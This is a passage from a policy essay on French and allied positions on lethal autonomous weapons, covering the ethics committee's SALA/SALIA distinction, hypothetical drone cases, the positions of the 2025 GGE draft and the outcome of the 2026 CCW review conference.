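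The committee's conditions fall under five headings: command, risk control, compliance, competence and confidence. For every mission, commanders must set the target, area, time and rules of engagement. Only they may change the targets or cancel the mission, and one SALIA may not give another a mission outside the original limits without their approval. France should conduct a full legal review whenever engineers build decision-making autonomy into a lethal weapon. It should also test the critical functions, train everyone from operators to strategic leaders, and keep national control over the most important software.

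The committee considers continued research "legitimate and vital" because France should not fall behind technically and its forces may have to defend themselves against an enemy's SALA. It wants strict ethical and legal controls on this research to prevent a gradual drift towards weapons outside human control.

### Two drones over a valley

In a hypothetical case, a French commander wants to destroy rocket launchers in a mountain valley. The commander studies the latest intelligence, marks out an uninhabited area of 10 km by 5 km, and sends a drone to search it between two and four in the afternoon. The drone may attack up to three launchers of a specified type. It finds five, then chooses and destroys three without anyone approving the individual strikes.

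This drone is a SALIA if it has adequate safeguards. The commander assessed the situation and set the limits, and the drone chose only among targets that the order already covered, so it would not have been allowed to attack a tank.

Jamming might cut the radio link at half past two. French joint doctrine, which the committee reproduces, requires a semi-autonomous system to keep strictly to the last orders it received. Those orders may tell the drone to return or wait, but the doctrine does not require either. The committee suggests constant communication, an abort device or self-destruction when the link fails, but only as options. So the drone could continue attacking for another ninety minutes, even if the commander learned at three o'clock that refugees had entered the valley.

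Pelliard, a naval specialist at the French research institute FMES, identifies three ways to control such a system: limits on the mission, justified trust that the system will respect them, and a human veto. Pelliard wants at least two of the three and warns that none is certain. If the link fails, the commander loses the veto and has only the limits and trust. Trust depends on the training data, and a system trained to recognise threats near Toulon may do badly at Abu Dhabi, where the landscape and the boats are different.

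A second drone has the same sensors and warhead, but its software can extend the search. Just before four it detects a launcher leaving the area, moves the boundary three kilometres and attacks. This drone is a SALA, and France rules it out. It would be a SALA even if it had never used this ability, because the definition covers what a weapon can do. If it could only request a larger area, and an officer had to assess the new ground and agree, it would be a SALIA.

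The commander could get much the same result by drawing a larger area at the start. The launcher would be destroyed in the same place, and the drone would count as a SALIA. France's rule requires an officer to consider the extra three kilometres before the drone attacks there, which is useful, but less so if the area is too large for anyone to assess properly. The committee sets no maximum area or duration, so it leaves open the same question as Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement".

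A drone that learns in flight is harder to classify. If it updated its criteria for identifying a launcher after each strike, its rules for engaging targets would change even though the boundary stayed the same. The committee thinks machine learning should take place offline, but in its formal guideline it asks only that the conditions for learning during a mission be clearly specified.

### Does the refusal exclude much?

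Jeangène Vilmer (2021), a member of the committee, asks in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* whether France has defined SALA "as something nobody ever wanted" while legitimising the more realistic SALIA. Some of his evidence supports this objection. He writes that full autonomy would make a weapon unpredictable and therefore "militarily useless". His list of existing weapons that might count as SALIA includes two loitering munitions, the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, which wait over an area before attacking.

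Jeangène Vilmer replies that the committee did not intend to legitimise any category. He argues that autonomy comes in degrees and that setting aside the extreme case lets people concentrate on the weapons that matter. SALIA can still be unethical, and whether one is acceptable depends on the conditions.

The refusal also has some practical value. A terrorist group or a reckless government might accept an unpredictable weapon, and the committee expected some to seek SALA. In 2026 the scientific director of the French arms company Thales told a parliamentary inquiry that crude versions would take limited resources to build. The refusal also requires French engineers to show that a weapon cannot leave its limits. This requirement may matter more as adaptive software becomes cheaper.

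Still, the objection seems largely right. France has given up few weapons that anyone is known to be planning, and most of the practical limits in its policy come from the conditions on SALIA. Those conditions mainly concern assurance, which makes French policy closer to British policy than the refusal suggests.

The limit may also be hard to maintain in wartime. Pribetich (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes*, a report for the National Assembly, calls the French criterion overly formal and open to circumvention. States could build weapons just below the threshold and keep the ability to make them more autonomous quickly in a war. A single software update might be enough to do this with the second drone.

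The committee says it cannot rule out "exceptional cases" in which overriding a weapon's specifications would bring a military advantage that commanders might accept. It also requires the chain of command to explicitly approve any new limits, even in an emergency. These two positions are compatible if a human always makes the exception, but the committee could have said so more clearly.

### What the 2025 opinion adds

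The 2021 opinion left out software that advises a commander but does not fire. The committee addressed such software in January 2025 in a second opinion, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, which covers AI throughout the forces. One example is DeMAIA, which monitors the feeds from six cameras on a Griffon armoured vehicle and draws a red rectangle around people or equipment up to three kilometres away.

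With such tools, the committee wants humans to evaluate the risks and decide whether to accept them. An operator or commander must keep the right to decide differently from the software. Intuitive doubts are legitimate, and a commander who has them should check "whenever possible".

That qualification matters because the committee also wants AI to help when there is no time to check. During a mass attack, it expects a tool to offer reliable "instinctive solutions" to an overloaded commander, and it wants commanders to be able to adjust how much the system does automatically. A commander with five seconds to decide can make much less use of the right to disagree, so safety depends on earlier testing. The committee requires each system to be tested and approved for defined uses, much as NATO's reliability principle does.

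Its advice on training is more concrete. Soldiers should learn to recognise when an AI function is degraded, compromised or inadequate, and keep their basic skills so that they can fight without it. A Griffon crew that has relied on red rectangles for two years may have become worse at searching a treeline and not discover this until the software fails.

The committee repeats that nobody can assign responsibility to an AI system. It now wants the ministry to define the responsibilities of manufacturers, programmers and the people who label training data, as well as those of commanders and users.

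The committee is more permissive about research than it was in 2021. It writes that the scope of research must remain open "without stipulating any prohibitions", because France needs to know what an enemy could use, but that ethical reflection should still guide the work. A French laboratory could therefore study a SALA that French forces may not use. The committee does not specify when an experimental model becomes a weapon that France has refused to make.

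### Is this still French policy?

In its initial response in 2021, the ministry promised to study the opinion and said the minister would comment later, according to the news site ActuIA. It also condemned any wish to develop, use or export weapons that can change their rules on lethal force beyond the limits first set, a description very close to the committee's definition of a SALA. In May 2021 Parly said that France "will always say no to killer robots".

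The ministry has therefore adopted the central distinction and the refusal of SALA. There seems to be no public list of which of the committee's 25 guidelines it accepted. Some of the guidelines describe things the ministry already did, such as legal reviews at each stage of a weapon's life. In May 2024 the ministry created an agency, AMIAD, to secure national control over military AI. This fits the committee's advice on sovereignty, but the ministry may well have created the agency without that advice.

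The policy still held in June 2026. Pierre Pribetich, the deputy who wrote the National Assembly report, describes the 2021 opinion as the basis of current French doctrine on SALA. His report accompanied his proposal for a resolution supporting a binding treaty. The European affairs committee amended the proposal and adopted it on 17 June, but such resolutions do not bind the government.

Constance Le Grip, a deputy from President Macron's party, successfully amended the resolution to say that its definition of autonomous weapons does not cover SALIA. She feared that the original wording would include systems that French forces already use or are developing, such as missile defences.

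Le Grip also wanted to replace "effective" human control with "appropriate" control, which she described as France's position in the UN talks. Under that standard, how much control is needed, and when, depends on the system and the mission, and stricter control beforehand can justify more autonomy later. Pribetich objected that effective control requires a person who understands the system and has the time, means and authority to stop it. The committee kept the word "effective". After losing its radio link, the first drone could meet Le Grip's standard but not Pribetich's.

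The deputies did not agree on what French doctrine requires. Pribetich writes that with a SALIA the final decision to engage remains human, and another deputy, Aurélien Saintoul, said that no French weapon operates without a "human in the loop". The 2021 opinion is less strict because it lets commanders assign engagement itself to the weapon. The European affairs committee voted to ask for a public clarification of the French position. To be useful, that clarification would have to settle whether a drone may attack a target that no person has seen, and whether it may continue once nobody can call it back.

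## Do allies still prefer internal rules to a treaty?

Just over half of NATO's members have said publicly they are ready to negotiate an international instrument on autonomous weapons. None of them has offered to give up its own testing and approval rules in return, so allies disagree mainly about whether internal rules are enough. The United States resists binding rules, and Britain has avoided committing itself.

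These talks cover autonomous weapons, not military AI as a whole, so an instrument they produced would not apply to planning software or to the American tool in the Dutch example, which only proposes targets. The UN handles the wider subject separately. In November 2025 a General Assembly committee approved one resolution on military AI in general by 166 votes to 5 and another on AI in nuclear command by 115 to 8, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

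### The case against an arms limit

Russia made the legal argument most bluntly in September 2026, at a meeting to prepare the review conference of the Conventional Weapons Convention. It said that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that nobody had made a convincing case for further prohibitions, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The US delegation was milder and wanted governments to spend more time "elaborating and clarifying" how the existing rules apply.

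Supporters of a treaty agree that existing law applies. Austria objected that governments would read it differently, leaving "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The talks suggest that Austria is right. Brazil considers that existing law already bars forces from using weapons whose effects they cannot anticipate or limit, yet the Convention's expert group could not agree to include that rule in its final report. If the law were as clear as Russia suggests, the group should have been able to restate it easily, although some governments may accept the rule and distrust the wording.

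A second worry is that rules will become outdated. In its 2022 paper, the British Ministry of Defence warned that any early limits British project teams imposed on themselves would risk being "arbitrary, constraining and habitually out-dated". In Annex C, on lethal autonomous weapons, the ministry applies similar reasoning to international rules, which it says must allow for rapid technical progress. It prefers "norms of use", best practice and codes of conduct. It also says that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any, but it does not define the term.

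This is a good argument against banning a particular kind of software, but it is much weaker against the Red Cross proposal of 2021, which restricts weapons by their effects and targets. The Red Cross wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that attack people, and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, within limits on time, area and scale, and with a person able to intervene. The British ship's missile defence could probably meet these conditions, since it fires at missiles over open sea. A drone that targets infantry would be banned regardless of its accuracy or software.

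Governments wrote a rule of this kind in 1995, when the Convention's parties adopted a protocol banning lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The protocol still lets armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, so the parties did not have to decide which laser technology was dangerous. They also acted before blinding lasers were in wide use. The precedent is encouraging but limited, because armies could do without these weapons quite easily. Many armies now want autonomous weapons, partly because a drone that needs no radio link is harder to jam.

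Annex C also predicts that governments will struggle to agree on definitions of full or partial autonomy, and British ministers later refused to adopt even a national definition. But in September 2026 the expert group, with Britain taking part, agreed by consensus on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, which the US delegation called flexible and clear. The difficulty of agreeing on definitions is therefore a less convincing reason to avoid negotiations than it was in 2022.

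Verification is a bigger problem. An inspector can count missiles, but two drones with identical hardware may differ only in whether their software waits for approval before firing, and an update can change that overnight. A treaty would probably have to rely on governments policing themselves and on investigations of suspected breaches. The blinding-laser protocol has no inspections either. NATO's internal rules are no easier for outsiders to check, so this is a stronger objection to a strict disarmament treaty than to common rules.

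The most serious argument against a treaty is that rivals might stay out or cheat. Singapore told the September meeting that a binding instrument would "hardly be considered effective" if the states most capable of building such weapons did not join. European governments have recently acted on a similar fear. In a March 2026 Reuters report, Le Poidevin linked several European withdrawals from the anti-personnel mine treaty to Russian threats.

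Internal rules, however, do not bind adversaries. If Britain tests its drones carefully and Russia does not, Britain is at a disadvantage with or without a treaty. A treaty would mainly take away the freedom to relax the rules quickly. The Pentagon can waive many of its own requirements through a monthly board, whereas a government leaving a treaty normally has to give notice and explain itself. That freedom may matter a great deal to a country that expects a war. Yet Finland, which has a long border with Russia, gave notice in 2025 that it would leave the mine treaty and in the same year declared itself ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons, so it apparently did not think that leaving one treaty ruled out negotiating another.

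### NATO's plan and the voluntary declarations

NATO has no position of its own on a treaty. In its 2022 plan for autonomous systems, NATO applied its six principles to systems that use AI and asked the Review Board to help put the principles into practice. For lethal autonomous weapons, it promised to follow the guiding principles that the Convention's parties endorsed in 2019. Under those principles, humanitarian law applies to such weapons and the Convention is "an appropriate framework" for the issue. NATO said its own work complements any guidelines "agreed or to be agreed" under the Convention.

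This arrangement lets allies with different views endorse the same plan. It also leaves any international rule to a forum where either Russia or the United States can block a decision. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together members of allied parliaments, has gone further by calling for an international convention in its Resolution 495, but the assembly cannot bind governments.

Political declarations fall between internal rules and a treaty, because governments that join them publicly accept international standards but take on no legal duty. In 2023 the United States launched a declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, and more than 50 states endorsed it, including Britain, France and Germany. It covers legal reviews, testing, training, oversight by senior officials and the ability to switch systems off. These standards resemble NATO's principles, but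 more states have endorsed them.

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, began in The Hague in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, Canada and the Netherlands. Such declarations have the advantage of covering targeting tools and other AI that the Geneva talks leave out. But the United States did not sign the A Coruña declaration even though it was voluntary, which weakens the case for such declarations as the realistic alternative to a treaty.

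### What would the draft rules have required?

In 2023 the Convention's parties asked their expert group, the GGE on LAWS, to write a set of "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, led the work from 2024, revising a draft after each round. The December 2025 version, the group's *Rolling text* (2025), shows how far the draft rules had developed.

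Its description of a lethal autonomous weapon is close to the usual definition. It includes systems that destroy only objects and systems whose target parameters a person sets beforehand. The British ship's automatic defence and the French drone that searches a valley for rocket launchers would therefore count.

The draft would not make either of them illegal just for counting as an autonomous weapon. It prohibits the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. For other autonomous weapons, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase close to Britain's own. Under the draft, governments should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and make sure that a weapon can be switched off in time or can destroy or disable itself.

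France had particular reason to like the provision that governments should ensure a weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human involvement, including by learning during the mission. This is close to the line France draws between SALA and SALIA. The draft would have added pressure to solve the problem of a lost radio link for the first French drone. But most of these practical measures use "should", so even a binding instrument with this wording would have left governments some discretion.

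The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people, but the draft does not include one. Article 36, a British campaign group, regrets the omission in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* but still supports negotiating on the basis of the text. Much of the draft would require allies to do what they already say they do, so its main attraction for them would be that other countries had to do the same.

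### Which allies wanted to negotiate?

In September 2025, 42 states declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations and said they were ready to begin. Article 36 counts 14 NATO members among them, but its own list contains 16, including France, Germany, Italy and Norway but not Britain. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined in November, bringing the total to 46, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025). The official United Nations paper (2025) omits Malawi and Samoa and so names 44. With Hungary, 17 of NATO's 32 members had signed.

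The 15 that had not signed included the United States, Canada, Poland, Türkiye and the three Baltic states. The Netherlands had not signed either, perhaps because it was chairing the talks. Support kept growing outside this group of signatories. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the total above 70 by September 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the Convention's 128 parties among them, just over half.

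Votes at the UN show broader but weaker support. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons urged the Convention's parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation". A General Assembly committee approved it by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full assembly adopted it by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

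A year later, a new resolution used stronger wording, calling on the parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The committee approved it on 29 October 2026 by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. The United States, which had also voted against in 2025, was the only NATO member to oppose the 2026 text. A vote in favour committed a state to little, though, since the resolution binds nobody and does not say that the instrument must be a treaty.

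Britain's position is the least clear. In September 2024 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, complained at the UN that militaries were using AI "without agreed rules". When Parliament asked the next month whether the government supported a treaty, a defence minister replied that Britain was working constructively within the Geneva talks. In May 2025 Britain helped lead a statement that called the Convention the best chance of progress. The campaign group Article 36 says the statement was meant to prevent discussions in New York, and accuses Britain of leading when it wants to stop something and staying silent when it could help. Britain may instead have thought that joining a pro-negotiation group would make it harder to win American support, though it has not said so publicly.

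Before the review conference, Britain, France and Germany reportedly backed negotiations that left open whether the outcome would be legally binding, while the United States wanted five years of work towards a non-binding text. Their statements at the September 2026 meeting only partly confirm this.

| Ally | Joint statement of 2025 | Public position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Signed | Negotiate a binding protocol and finish a draft in 2027 |
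| Norway | Signed | A strong mandate to negotiate prohibitions and regulations |
| France | Signed | The mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations", but France would accept another that won consensus |
| Germany | Signed | A new mandate to deepen work on "a meaningful instrument"; no mention of negotiations |
| Britain | Did not sign | A new mandate with broad support; no mention of negotiations |
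| United States | Did not sign | A mandate of several years with more meetings; no mention of five years or of legal status |

The American statement left room for both a treaty and voluntary guidelines, although Løvold writes that Washington had made clear elsewhere that it preferred guidelines. France and Germany were more cautious in their statements than in the paper they had both signed a year earlier, perhaps to keep Russia and the United States in the process.

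### The review conference of November 2026

By then the draft had become weaker. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report included the description of autonomous weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures on risk and accountability. In den Bosch called the result "monumental", but Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

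Brazil told the United Nations meeting that the final report no longer mentioned reliability, predictability or traceability. NATO's members, including the United States, had already accepted reliability and traceability as internal policy in their own principles. Limits on a weapon's ability to change its mission parameters, the provision closest to France's refusal of SALA, were not kept as an agreed rule, and France listed them among the subjects that still needed work.

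Seven countries then proposed negotiating a new protocol, which would bind the states that joined it. Belgium was the only NATO member among them; the others were Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, reports that the seven wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028. A clear majority of the parties initially backed his timetable.

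The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with a dispute over its agenda. Russia wanted to restrict when observers could speak, mainly because the European Union had used its time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Although they disagreed about a treaty, the United States, Britain and Germany had all objected to Russia's conditions at two related meetings the week before (Løvold 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*).

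Once the substantive talks began, supporters of a treaty made one concession after another. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account, though its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty. The proposed protocol first became an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and an hour and a half later both were gone from the text.

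The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts are to continue their work in 2027 and finish by 2028, but the parties have not committed to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The instrument could be a treaty, a set of guidelines or a mixture of the two.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called this "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. That is partly right, because the previous mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument and the new one is to write the instrument itself. But the parties had already spent three years on the elements, and nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. Løvold's judgement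 that Russia and the United States got what they wanted seems more accurate. Both countries had helped to weaken the text, and Russia was responsible for removing "negotiate" at the end.

Supporters could still negotiate a treaty outside the Convention, without Russia or the United States. In den Bosch warned in March of a breakaway treaty, and just before the conference the head of the Norwegian Red Cross urged Norway to prepare a parallel process. The models are the 1997 mine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty, which governments also negotiated outside the Convention. Britain prefers to work within the Convention, so it would have to decide whether it wanted a treaty enough to negotiate one elsewhere.

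A breakaway treaty would also divide NATO, since some allies would accept limits that the United States rejected. The alliance has coped with such a division over the cluster munitions treaty, which the United States never joined. That treaty expressly lets its parties operate alongside countries that have not joined. A similar clause would let Belgian and American forces keep working together, but their governments would still have to settle what a Belgian officer may do when the only weapon available is an American autonomous one.
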